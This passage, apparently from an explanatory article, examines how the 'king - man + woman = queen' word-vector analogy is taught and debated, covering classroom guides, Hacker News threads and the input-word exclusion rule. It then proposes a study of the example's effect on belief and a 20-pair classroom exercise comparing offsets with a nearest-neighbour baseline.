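In the same sessions, a pupil showed a misconception that a teacher can correct. The pupil was puzzled to find "smart" close to "dumb", but realised while talking it over that one word can often replace the other in a sentence, which then has a different meaning but still makes sense.

The *Embeducation Teacher Guide* describes an 80-minute lesson with vectors trained on a Harry Potter book. Pupils draw a mind map of how Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, understands speech before the lesson and another after it. The two maps could be compared, but the guide reports no results. Its answer key teaches that the two pairs of words in an analogy should be about the same distance apart, which leaves out the direction of the offsets.

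The guide's explanations are also too easy to fit to the results. It says Harry is closer to Dumbledore than to Voldemort because Harry and Dumbledore are both good, yet it lists Dumbledore and Harry's owl among Voldemort's five nearest neighbours.

In the Women Writers Project's *Struggling to Teach with Word Vectors*, a scholar who uses word vectors in research describes failing to find a workable way to teach with them.

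### Arguments on Hacker News

Learners also argue about the example in public. These discussions show how people reason from the results, but they can't show how common a view is, because the participants are anonymous and choose to take part.

In May 2025 a programmer showed users of the technology forum Hacker News a calculator that adds and subtracts word embeddings. In the thread, as copied on the site frontpage, one user asks whether the king example is "just very cherry picked", and another replies "100%". A third says that the word closest to the result is usually "king". Another user links to Huber's essay, and the programmer confirms that the calculator excludes the words in the query.

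Several users read sexism into single answers. Man - intelligence gave "woman", and so did man - brain. But other users got "woman" from man - age and man - hand. The most likely explanation is that "woman" is the nearest noun to "man" once the calculator has excluded "man", so it comes up almost no matter what users subtract. In another exchange, a user saw bias when doctor - man + woman gave "medical practitioner". Someone replied that one more query, doctor - woman + man, gave the same answer, which removed the evidence for the claim.

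In a second thread, from early 2026 and also copied on frontpage, users discuss Migdał's article on the king analogy. One user links to a video about embeddings as evidence that they contain "human knowledge". Another says that this kind of linearity "never was a thing in practice". A third tested the analogy with a recent embedding model, qwen3-embedding:8b, and 22 candidate words, including "king". "Queen" came first with a similarity of 0.851, and "king" second with 0.803.

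This is an informal test with a hand-picked list, but the list's length doesn't affect whether "queen" or "king" is closer. The common correction, that the real answer is "king", is therefore also false for some models. The same user then searched 100,000 words with a smaller version of the model, and "queen" was again the top answer, though the user doesn't say whether the input words were allowed as answers. Another sum in that run was stronger - strong + nation, which gave "country". The user counted this among the expected answers, but "nation" has no comparative form, and "country" is probably close to "nation" anyway.

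### How to measure the effect on belief

No published study seems to have measured whether the king example changes anyone's belief in the linear representation hypothesis. The tests with pupils measured enjoyment, ease of use and recall. The forum threads contain strong opinions, but there is no way to tell whether the example caused them.

A suitable study would randomly assign people who are new to embeddings to one of three short lessons. One group would see the usual king sum. Another would see the same sum with the input words allowed as answers, alongside the nearest-neighbour baseline. The third would learn only that similar words have nearby vectors. Everyone would estimate how likely it is that neural networks represent some features as directions, and how likely it is that they represent all features this way. They would give these estimates before the lesson, straight after it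 and two weeks later.

The researchers should also ask for predictions that they can check. Participants could estimate the chance that a given model will answer each of 20 new analogies correctly, with and without the exclusion rule. The Brier score measures how good such estimates are:

$$
\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} (p_i - y_i)^2
$$

Here p is the estimated probability, and y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. About 64 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

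The usual lesson would be misleading if it made people more likely to believe that all features are directions, but it would be working if it made them more likely to believe only that some are, and improved their predictions. The corrected lesson would have the same fault as Rasa's conclusion if it left people expecting no regularity at all and predicting worse than the group that never saw an analogy.

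### An exercise with 20 pairs

A teacher can run a smaller investigation in one lesson, using downloaded vectors and a program that allows the input words. The class should agree on the pairs before anyone opens the program, and keep all of them whatever happens. These 20 would do:

- **People:** man/woman, boy/girl, father/mother, son/daughter, brother/sister, husband/wife, uncle/aunt, nephew/niece, grandfather/grandmother
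- **Titles and roles:** king/queen, prince/princess, duke/duchess, emperor/empress, actor/actress, waiter/waitress, hero/heroine, monk/nun
- **Animals:** bull/cow, stallion/mare, rooster/hen

With man and woman as the example pair, 19 questions remain. For each, pupils write down three words: the word nearest to the sum when any word is allowed, the nearest when the input words are excluded, and the word nearest to b, other than b itself. For the king question, Rasa's vectors would give "king", "queen" and "kings".

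Then the class measures the offsets directly by calculating the cosine between every two of them, which gives 190 cosines for twenty word pairs. Each pupil shuffles the feminine words so that none stays with its partner, calculates another 190 cosines, and compares the averages. Because each pupil makes a separate shuffle, the result doesn't depend on one lucky shuffle.

| Question | What a yes would teach | What a no would teach |
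|---|---|---|
| Is the partner usually nearest when every word is allowed? | In these vectors, the usual claim about the sum is literally true for most pairs | The usual answers depend on the exclusion rule |
| Does the offset method find more partners than the nearest neighbour does? | The step from man to woman helps to identify the partner | The test gives no sign that the offset helps |
| Are the true offsets more parallel than the shuffled ones? | Matching the right partners makes the offsets more regular | The vectors may only separate masculine words from feminine ones |

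Pupils should look at the questions that only one of the two methods, the offset or the baseline, answers correctly. If there are six and the offset method gets all of them right, luck is unlikely to explain it, since six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. A lead of one or two answers means little. If the baseline finds nearly every partner, the offset method has little room to improve, and the comparison with shuffled pairs is the better test.

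The offset method could also beat the baseline even if shuffling made no difference. In that case, the offset would be moving the search towards feminine words in general, and closeness to b would be picking out the right one. Pupils can then repeat the exercise with 20 whole/part pairs, such as car/engine, to see how much of what they learned about gender applies to another relation.
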